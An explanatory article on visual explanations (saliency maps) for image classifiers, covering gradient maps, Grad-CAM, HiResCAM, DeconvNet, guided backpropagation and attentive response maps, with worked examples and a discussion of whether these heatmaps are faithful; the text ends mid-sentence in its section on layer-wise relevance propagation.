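# Visual explanations of image models from transposed convolutions and learned embeddings, and whether they are faithful

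## Image models, embeddings and heatmaps

A visual explanation of an image model shows which parts of an image drove the model's output. It is usually a heatmap, an image-sized grid of scores overlaid on the image in colour, and is often called a saliency map or an attribution map. A doctor might use one to check whether a skin-cancer classifier based its answer on the lesion, and an engineer might use one to find out why a model mistook a dog for a cat. Some methods run the trained network backward from its output toward the pixels, often with an operation called transposed convolution. Others use embeddings, the vectors of numbers in which a network represents an image, or train another network to produce the heatmap. With any of these methods, a heatmap can look sensible without matching what the model computed.

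### From pixels to scores

Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional neural networks. An image enters such a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights learned in training. The layer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, then shifts the filter and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map. For a single-channel image I and a k × k filter F, the entry in row i and column j is

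A(i, j) = Σ I(i+p−1, j+q−1) · F(p, q), summed over p and q from 1 to k.

A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer runs across all 64 at once. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that only a few inputs contribute to each output and that the same weights apply at every location. Feature maps therefore keep the spatial layout of the image, which heatmap methods depend on. For example, the top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image.

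Two simpler operations usually follow a convolution. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Max-pooling divides a feature map into small blocks and keeps the largest value in each, so a block holding 1, 7, 3 and 2 becomes 7. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image, but it also discards the position of the 7 within the block. After several rounds of pooling, the maps are coarse. VGG-16, a network that many heatmap papers use, reduces a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to 14 × 14 feature maps at its last convolutional layer.

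The final layers combine these maps into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Just before the classification layer, the network represents the whole image as a single vector, called an embedding. In *CS 4803 / 7643*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, Batra describes a network whose embedding has 4,096 numbers, and compares a test image's nearest neighbours in that space with those in raw pixels. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together, even if their pixels differ almost entirely, as they may in two photographs of the same animal in different poses.

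The other common design is the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of attention. Each attention layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patch vectors, using weights that the network computes for each image. Information can therefore cross the whole image in one layer, while a convolution spreads it a few pixels at a time. The last layer again produces an embedding, either from an extra vector added for this purpose or from the average of the patch vectors.

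### Transposed convolution

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so one can write it as a matrix. Take an image of four pixels in a row, x = (1, 0, 2, 1), and the filter (1, 2). The filter fits in three places and gives 1·1 + 2·0 = 1, then 1·0 + 2·2 = 4, then 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, so the output is y = (1, 4, 4). The product y = Cx gives the same result when the matrix C has the rows

(1, 2, 0, 0)
(0, 1, 2, 0)
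(0, 0, 1, 2).

A two-dimensional convolution can also be written as a matrix, and only the size of the matrix changes. Dumoulin and Visin flatten a 4 × 4 image into 16 numbers and write a 3 × 3 filter as a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the nine filter weights and seven zeros.

Transposed convolution multiplies by Cᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. It takes three numbers and returns four. Each value of y goes back to the two pixels it came from, scaled by the same two weights, and contributions that land on the same pixel add up:

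1·(1, 2, 0, 0) + 4·(0, 1, 2, 0) + 4·(0, 0, 1, 2) = (1, 6, 12, 8).

The values are back in the right places, but they differ from the input. The second pixel was 0 and is now 6, because the filter covers it together with its brighter neighbour. No operation could recover x from y alone, since the row (−7, 4, 0, 2) also gives (1, 4, 4). A transposed convolution is guaranteed to restore only the shape of the input, so Dumoulin and Visin advise against the common name "deconvolution", which in mathematics means the inverse of a convolution. DeconvNet, the method in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), keeps the older name and sends feature-map values back toward the pixels.

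Ordinary training uses the same operation. Training adjusts a network's weights using the derivative of its error with respect to every intermediate value, which backpropagation computes by working from the output toward the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that at a convolutional layer, this step multiplies the derivatives by the transposed matrix, Cᵀ. Heatmap methods differ largely in what they send back through Cᵀ (derivatives, or the feature-map values themselves) and what they do with it at each ReLU.

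### The gradient map

The gradient map sends back true derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly. If the logit were S = w·I + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit at that image. For a colour photograph, the map keeps the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels c:

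M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|.

One backward pass computes the whole map. At a convolution, it multiplies the derivatives by the transposed matrix. A ReLU passes them where its input was positive and blocks them elsewhere, and max-pooling sends each one back to the position that held the maximum. The method uses the logit rather than the probability, which can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for optimising logits in a companion technique that generates a typical image of a class.

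The four-pixel example shows what such a map measures. Suppose the logit is S = y₁ − y₂ + 2y₃ = 1 − 4 + 8 = 5. All three outputs are positive, so a ReLU would change nothing, and sending the derivatives (1, −1, 2) back through Cᵀ gives (1, 1, 0, 4). The second pixel scores 1 although its value is zero and it adds nothing to the logit. The third pixel, the brightest of the four, scores 0 because its effects through y₂ and y₃ cancel. The gradient map measures sensitivity, meaning how far the logit would move if a pixel changed slightly. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel's value instead gives each pixel's contribution, (1, 0, 0, 4), and these add up to the logit of 5. A viewer cannot tell from a heatmap's colours whether it shows sensitivity or contribution.

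### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives up fine detail and stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to larger things such as object parts but still keep their layout. Write Aₖ for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of positions in it. Each map receives one weight, the average derivative of the logit over its positions:

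αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions i, j.

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), summed over all k.

The ReLU keeps only regions that count toward the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16, to the size of the photograph, which produces its typical soft blobs.

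In this example, a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, and its logit is a weighted sum of their eight values. The logit's derivatives average 1 over map 1 and −1 over map 2, so Grad-CAM subtracts map 2 from map 1 and sets negative values to zero.

| Position | Map 1 | Its derivative | Map 2 | Its derivative | Map 1 − map 2 | Grad-CAM | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
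| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The last column shows each value multiplied by its own derivative, summed over the two maps. Its entries add up to the logit, 7. Grad-CAM colours the bottom right corner two-thirds as strongly as the top left, even though the bottom right lowered the logit by 1. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each map and so gives the whole map a single weight. Map 1 is active in two corners, but the network uses only one of them.

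Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described this flaw and proposed the last column as the fix, which they called HiResCAM. They proved that when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, HiResCAM shows exactly what each position contributed to the logit. Their proof does not extend to networks with several such layers, such as VGG-16. In many other networks the flaw does not arise. ResNets, for example, average each feature map to one number before the final layer, so all the derivatives within a map are equal and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture.

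Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether heatmaps highlight pixels that a network cannot use. They trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet, fixing at zero every weight leading from the lower nine rows of the final feature maps to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the output. Top-five accuracy on the validation images was 87.0%, against 90.4% for an otherwise identical network without this restriction. They then made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the unusable strip and another of the same class above it. On average, the part of the Grad-CAM map in the strip had 22.7% of the size of the whole map, measured as the square root of the summed squares. HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the strip, but it also left 61% of the image blank, including a wide band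 that could affect the output. Its exactness at the level of feature maps therefore does not fully carry over to pixels.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to image models. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a text heatmap marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong.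 Users would soon make better decisions with this heatmap, even though it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Some early work checked whether heatmaps of photographs covered the object. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. This is a fair test of finding objects, but as a test of explanation it assumes that the model used the object. Draelos and Carin object that if a model recognises trains by the tracks and boats by the water, a faithful heatmap highlights the tracks and water, and one that covers the boat is wrong.

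Classifiers rely on backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of normal images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For models trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer. That figure is probably too high, because the pasting itself lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 82.3% even with backgrounds of the right class. The 6-to-14-point gap avoids this problem because both accuracies were measured on pasted images.

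Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two newer and widely used models that match pictures with text, can still be misled by links between objects and their usual backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, warn that image classifiers in general can fail catastrophically when objects appear against unusual backgrounds.

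People may prefer the less faithful heatmap. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for a network on which HiResCAM is provably exact. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object; for sofas, Grad-CAM led on focus by 80% to 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with hand-drawn object outlines, scoring 31.8 against 29.1, so choosing between the methods by eye or by overlap would have favored the less faithful one.

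Heatmaps can still reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong features, but it is harder to use them to show that it relies on the right ones. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on image-search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The gain is consistent with the heatmaps, although balancing such a skewed set would probably have helped regardless of what they showed. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) found that heatmaps for a skin-lesion classifier sometimes highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which is a good reason to distrust the prediction. It also cautions that a heatmap centred on the lesion does not yet justify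 believing that the model learned anything clinically meaningful.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation against. Draelos and Carin hold that only a mathematical proof can establish faithfulness, which rules out most networks and most methods. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Most researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models. In one such test, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how far the class score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means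 no relation, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a sharper-looking method that alters the derivatives at each ReLU. Grad-CAM agreed with the covering test more than guided backpropagation did, but still only weakly. Deletion and insertion tests similarly remove or restore pixels in the order of their heatmap scores.

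## DeconvNet: running a convolutional network backward

A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but researchers understood little of how it worked. They could look at the first layer's filters, which act directly on pixels, but later filters act on feature maps and are hard to interpret by themselves. DeconvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus, takes a single value deep inside the network and draws a picture of the pattern that produced it. Later users have often treated these pictures as explanations of the network's answer, which is a stronger claim than saying they show what activates one feature map.

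### From one activation to a picture

DeconvNet starts with an ordinary forward pass of an image through the trained network. The user picks one activation, which is a single value in a feature map, and DeconvNet sets every other value in that layer to zero. It then works back toward the image, unpooling, rectifying and filtering at each layer.

Unpooling approximately reverses max-pooling. It uses the position of each maximum, which DeconvNet records during the forward pass in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. Each value returns to its recorded position, and zeros fill the rest of the block. Rectifying applies a ReLU to the backward signal. Feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Filtering applies a transposed convolution with the network's own filters to reconstruct the layer below.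 The steps repeat until they reach the pixels.

A row of five pixels and the filter (1, 2) are enough to show one round:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 3, 0, 1, 0, 4 |
| Convolution and ReLU | 3, 2, 1, 8 |
| Max-pooling in blocks of two | 3, 8 |
| Keep one activation | 0, 8 |
| Unpool with the switches | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| Rectify | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| Transposed convolution | 0, 0, 0, 8, 16 |

The picture correctly marks the two pixels the filter used to compute the 8. But it makes the fourth pixel half as bright as the fifth, even though the fourth is black and added nothing to the 8. Zeiler and Fergus describe a DeconvNet picture as resembling a small piece of the image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. In this example, the weighting depends on the filter and not on the pixels' values. Once the user has chosen an activation, the image affects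 the picture only through the switches.

### What the feature maps responded to

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer network they trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Each picture the method produces shows only what activated a feature map in one photograph. To see what a map responds to in general, they found its nine strongest activations across the validation images, produced a picture for each, and printed them beside the matching patches of the photographs.

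Maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in the third responded to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. Zeiler and Fergus also made these pictures at intervals during training, and found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. They took this as a reason not to stop training early.

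The nine patches for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but their DeconvNet pictures showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in the foreground. The map plausibly responds to grass, which would have been harder to notice from the patches alone because a viewer would naturally look for a link between the foreground objects. Confirming this would require changing the grass and checking whether the map's response fell.

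### Repairing the first layer

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve the design that had won in 2012. They retrained that network and examined its first two layers. The first-layer filters had picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few of medium scale. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely. They traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which means that each filter moved 4 pixels at a time.

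They cut the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new pictures were cleaner, and the network made fewer errors on the validation images. The correct class was missing from its five highest-scoring classes for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1%, and its top class was wrong for 38.4%, down from 40.5%.

The accuracy gain shows that the pictures were useful for engineering, but it is weaker evidence that they were faithful. Halving the stride gives the first layer about four times as many positions, which could improve accuracy whether or not aliasing was the problem. Part of the diagnosis also did not need DeconvNet, since anyone can view first-layer filters directly.

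### Covering parts of the image

For a more direct check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. This occlusion test needs no backward pass. They recorded which class had the highest probability, the probability of the correct class, and the total activity in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

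In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus found that a map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its DeconvNet picture, and concluded that the pictures show the structure that excites the map. This is good evidence for the maps they tested, because the covering test uses neither the switches nor the transposed filters.

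The other two photographs show that a faithful picture of one feature map can still mislead about the network's answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. Someone who had seen only the DeconvNet picture would have concluded that the network recognised the car by its lettering. In a photograph of people with a dog, the strongest map responded to the people's faces, but the probability depended on the dog. The final layers combine many feature maps, each with its own weight, so the most active map may have little influence on the answer.

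Zeiler and Fergus also inferred from these photographs that the network locates the object and does not merely use the surrounding scene. Three examples cannot support such a general conclusion. Xiao and colleagues later swapped the backgrounds of images and found that ImageNet classifiers use both the object and the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded how the network's features changed. If the network represents "left eye" as a distinct part, covering it should change the features in a similar way in every photograph. They scored how much the direction of change, up or down, differed between pairs of photographs. In the fifth layer this disagreement score was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In the seventh layer the gap had almost disappeared, at 0.068 to 0.069 against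 0.073. They suggested that the upper layers may do more to distinguish breeds. The sample is small, but the result fits the DeconvNet pictures, in which some fourth-layer maps respond to dogs' faces.

One weakness of the occlusion test is that the square adds edges that were not in the photograph, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the colour of the square affects which regions appear important. Their software therefore lets the user choose the colour or fill the square with random pixel values, which are less likely to look like a new object.

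### Networks without max-pooling

DeconvNet gets its information about the image from the pooling switches, so it has trouble with networks that have no pooling layers. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built such networks in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) by replacing each max-pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2, which also shrinks the feature maps. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their best network without pooling had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for an equally large network with pooling. On ImageNet, a larger version came within half a percentage point of the 2012 winner with about a sixth of its parameters.

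Without switches, a DeconvNet picture shows the same pattern for a given filter whatever the photograph. Springenberg and colleagues obtained clear patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp or recognisable structure in higher layers. They reasoned that a high-level feature responds to many things that look different, such as a dog in any pose, so no single pattern can represent it. A useful picture would have to depend on a specific photograph, so the method needed another way to use information from that photograph.

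Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with ordinary backpropagation layer by layer and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation zeroes the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet zeroes it where the backward signal itself is negative. The gradient map that backpropagation produces therefore uses information about the photograph at every ReLU, even in a network without pooling.

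### Three rules for the ReLU

Springenberg and colleagues combined the two checks in a method they called guided backpropagation. Write y for the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R for the signal that reaches it on the way back. The gradient passes R on if y is positive, DeconvNet passes it on if R is positive, and guided backpropagation passes it on only if both are. Otherwise each method sends back zero. Here are the three rules applied to four units:

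| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value y | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active and lowered the activation being explained. The gradient keeps this negative effect, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard it. Unit 2 was inactive, so a slight change to it would have had no effect, but DeconvNet still gives it a score of 2. Guided backpropagation avoids that error and keeps only unit 3, which was active and raised the activation.

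Discarding negative signals can change the sign of a pixel's score. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, each through a weight of 1, and the backward signals at these units are 3 and −5. The gradient at the pixel is 3 − 5 = −2, so making the pixel brighter would lower the activation. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both drop the −5 and give the pixel a score of 3, so a viewer would think the pixel supports the activation. Both methods are forms of modified backpropagation, which passes a score backward by a rule other than the true derivative, so their output is not the gradient of the network.

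Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods on their ImageNet network. To give DeconvNet the switches it needs, they replaced the strides with max-pooling after training. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because the change might have disadvantaged DeconvNet, they repeated the comparison on a network that had used max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures.

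They judged all of this by eye, so the comparison does not establish whether the pictures are faithful. Grün and colleagues also drew guided pictures for four networks and noticed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused ones, but they showed only two photographs. There is reason to doubt that sharpness is a good sign. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation agreed with their occlusion test less well than the blurrier Grad-CAM did. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, also found that DeconvNet and guided pictures stay almost the same whichever class the user asks about.

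### Attentive response maps of crystals

Scientists have used these methods to argue that a network gets the right answer for the right reason. In materials science, for example, Ziletti, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to sort crystals by symmetry (*Insightful classification of crystal structures using deep learning*, 2017). Existing software checks which rotations and reflections leave a crystal unchanged, but removing a single atom destroys most of these symmetries. Ziletti and colleagues instead simulated how a wave scatters from a cluster of about 250 atoms, which gives a diffraction image, a pattern of bright peaks on a dark background. They stored each image at 64 × 64 pixels, with one colour channel for each of the crystal's three axes.

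They used 10,517 crystals in seven classes and trained a small network with six convolutional layers on 90% of them. It classified all the remaining crystals correctly. It was also correct on every crystal after they removed 40% of the atoms at random, and on 97% after they removed 60%, although its training data included no damaged crystals. A standard symmetry program, Spglib, almost never gave the original class once 1% of the atoms were missing. That comparison is a little unfair, since the low symmetry Spglib reports for a damaged crystal is technically correct.

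To find out how the network reached its answers, they drew attentive response maps, a variant of DeconvNet. *Understanding Anatomy Classification Through Attentive Response Maps* (Kumar, Menkovski and colleagues, 2016) had applied this method to X-rays. It selects the n most active feature maps in the last convolutional layer, sends each one back to the pixels separately, and keeps the largest value at each pixel. Kumar and colleagues trained three networks to recognise 24 parts of the body. The most accurate network classified 95.6% of test images correctly, and its maps for hands and feet followed bones that radiology texts describe as landmarks. The maps of the two weaker networks were less specific. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best network used the same landmarks as an expert. But they had set n to 25 because that number brought the maps closest to the landmarks with the fewest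 feature maps, so the agreement partly results from how they tuned the method.

The code for the crystal study is in ai4materials, an open-source Python library that can reproduce the study's results, according to Ziletti's *Welcome to ai4materials's documentation!*. The source code (Ziletti, 2018) adds up the values in each feature map and selects the maps with the highest totals. It keeps only the largest value in each selected map and sends it back through the transposed filters. Although the procedure is named DeconvNet in the code, it differs from Zeiler and Fergus's method in two ways. At each convolutional layer, it sets the signal to zero wherever the forward response was not positive and then applies a ReLU, which is the rule of guided backpropagation. It also records no pooling switches, and undoes max-pooling by copying each value across its whole block.

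Without the switches, the maps are less precise. In the five-pixel example, copying the 8 across its block gives (0, 0, 8, 8) instead of (0, 0, 0, 8), and the transposed convolution turns this into (0, 0, 8, 24, 16). The brightest pixel in the map is now the fourth, which is black in the input image.

Ziletti and colleagues drew the four most active feature maps in the first, third and last convolutional layers. Maps from deeper layers covered more diffraction peaks. For each class, the sum of the last-layer maps resembled the diffraction images of that class. From this they concluded that the network had learned the features an expert would use, the peaks and their arrangement, and relied on them for its decisions. *Small Angle Scattering Techniques on In Situ Adsorption Studies*, a later review, similarly describes attentive response maps as a way to see which features of a diffraction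 pattern matter most for classification.

The maps do not support a claim that strong. The program chooses feature maps by their total activity and never uses the layers that turn them into a class, so it cannot distinguish maps that influence the classification from those that are only active, like the map for the lettering on the car. The resemblance to the diffraction images is also weak evidence, because those images contain little besides peaks. Any method that redraws parts of its input would produce peaks in the right arrangement, whatever the network had learned.

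Another experiment by Ziletti and colleagues, which did not involve the maps, is more informative. In a body-centred cubic crystal, each cube of atoms has one more atom at its centre, and removing all the central atoms leaves a simple cubic crystal. They removed the central atoms in steps of 10%. The network classified the damaged crystals as body-centred cubic until about three-quarters of the central atoms were gone. Its classification then became uncertain, and when none were left it chose simple cubic with high confidence. The classification therefore depended on the central atoms, which distinguish the two classes, though the experiment does not show which peaks the network used.

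*Convolutional neural networks*, a tutorial from the same group by Ziletti, Leitherer and colleagues, teaches attentive response maps on handwritten digits. It computes the maps by guided backpropagation from a class score, whereas the crystal study uses the same name for a different calculation. In one exercise, students train another network, even a bad one, and check whether its maps look similar. The same comparison would be a useful control for the crystal maps, especially since Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation can roughly reproduce the input image even when a network's weights are random.

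## Why deconvolution images mostly redraw the input

A DeconvNet picture depends on the activation the user selects and the information the method keeps from the forward pass. If the picture explains the selected activation, it should change when the user selects another one. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* and found that the picture hardly changes.

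### Eight reversed networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi gave every layer a reverse layer, which receives the signal from above and can also use information from the forward pass. The reverse of a convolution is its transpose, which uses only the filters. A ReLU can supply a mask that records which of its inputs were positive, and max-pooling can supply switches that record where each maximum was. They combined four rules for reversing the ReLU with two for reversing pooling (following the switches, or putting each value at the centre of its block) to get eight reversed networks.

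| ReLU rule | Uses the forward mask | Drops negative signals on the way back | Picture has clear edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeconvNet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient | Yes | No | No |
| Pass everything | No | No | No |

Each of the eight networks produced an image of one strongly activated unit for a photograph of a trilobite. Edges appeared only when the network dropped negative signals. The switches mattered less than expected. Guided backpropagation without them still gave a recognisable trilobite, arguably a crisper one than DeconvNet's.

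Mahendran and Vedaldi then kept the masks and switches from one photograph and changed only the selected unit. They tried the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deeper layers. In the last layer, where each unit stands for a class, the pictures for different classes looked much alike. They concluded that the masks and switches largely determine the picture, and that it gives little information about the selected unit.

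Masks and switches record where units were active, but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them with phase in the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. A wave's phase sets its position, and its amplitude sets its strength. Keeping the phases and replacing the amplitudes with random numbers leaves the image's edges visible. Similarly, a reversed network can redraw a photograph's edges from almost any starting signal.

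The pictures still contained useful information about where the object was. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to start a segmentation program on 4,276 photographs and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap, gradient maps from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, scored 57.1 and guided pictures 55.6. DeconvNet scored 48.3, little better than the 46.3 for a fixed blob in the middle of the image. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the network's training classes, so the maps could pick out objects the network had no class for. This makes sense if they mark whatever stands out in the photograph.

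### What random filters send back

Nie and colleagues explained the redrawing mathematically, starting with an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, and its weights are sampled from a normal distribution with mean zero. Because the network has learned nothing, a picture of what it learned should be noise.

Consider one patch of the image, written as a vector y. Guided backpropagation sends filter wᵢ back to this patch only if the filter's response was positive and the weight vᵢ from that response to the logit is also positive. The patch therefore receives

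Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

The filters point in all directions, but the condition keeps only those within 90 degrees of the patch. For example, if a patch has two pixels, (2, 1), and there are eight filters of length 1 at 45-degree intervals, all with the same positive weight to the logit, then four filters respond positively: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). These four add up to (2.4, 1.0), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch, whereas all eight would add up to zero.

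With many random filters, the parts at right angles to the patch cancel. If the filters that did not respond positively count as zero, the average over all the filters is

(c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch vector. Each patch gets back a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. This gives Nie and colleagues' theorem: with enough random filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input, whichever class the user asks about. The proof assumes that all patches have the same length. Real patches do not, and since each copy comes back divided by ‖y‖, faint texture would look stronger than it does in the photograph.

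The other two methods, the gradient and DeconvNet, produce noise in this network. The gradient keeps negative values of vᵢ, so it subtracts about as many filters as it adds. DeconvNet drops the negative values but has no mask, so it adds up filters from all directions and they cancel.

When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, DeconvNet's output changed from noise to a recognisable picture. The largest response in a block is usually positive, so the switches send the signal back mostly to filters that responded positively, much as the missing mask would. The match is imperfect because a block may contain several positive responses or none, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

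The recovery also depends on small filters. The number of filters that guarantees a good copy grows with the number of weights in each one. For a 3 × 3 colour filter, which has 27 weights, about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues compared a random convolutional network with a random fully connected one, in which every unit takes the whole image as input. The fully connected network gave a poorer picture than 64 convolutional filters with 147 weights each, even though it had 70,000 hidden units with 12,288 weights each and the image was reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

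Training makes the copy of the input less complete. Early filters learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 only up to its fifth convolutional block and left the later layers random. The guided backpropagation image was almost the same as with the fully trained network. The trained convolutional filters therefore affect what the image leaves out, but the classification layers contribute very little.

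The proposed explanation is that the units in the first fully connected layer have similar sets of weights, so each sends back nearly the same picture. The image for any class is then a weighted sum of these nearly identical pictures. The evidence for this similarity comes from histograms for only two units, so it is less secure than the theorem about random filters.

Two tests on VGG-16 fit the theory. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two logits at random, drew a picture for each and measured the distance between the pictures. On average, the distance was much larger for gradient maps than for DeconvNet or guided pictures. They also altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked much the same but the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the DeconvNet and guided pictures hardly changed, which means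 they were not explaining the network's answer.

These tests do not show that gradient maps are faithful. The distances between gradient maps for different classes were also large in a random VGG-16, whose classes are meaningless, and two patterns of noise are also far apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi, judging a few examples by eye, had seen little change in gradient maps when they swapped units. These observations could both be right if the specks change from class to class but stay on the same object.

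### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes the backward rule at every layer and not only at the ReLU. It treats the logit as a quantity, called relevance, and shares it out among the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. An input with value xᵢ that reaches unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, so its relevance is

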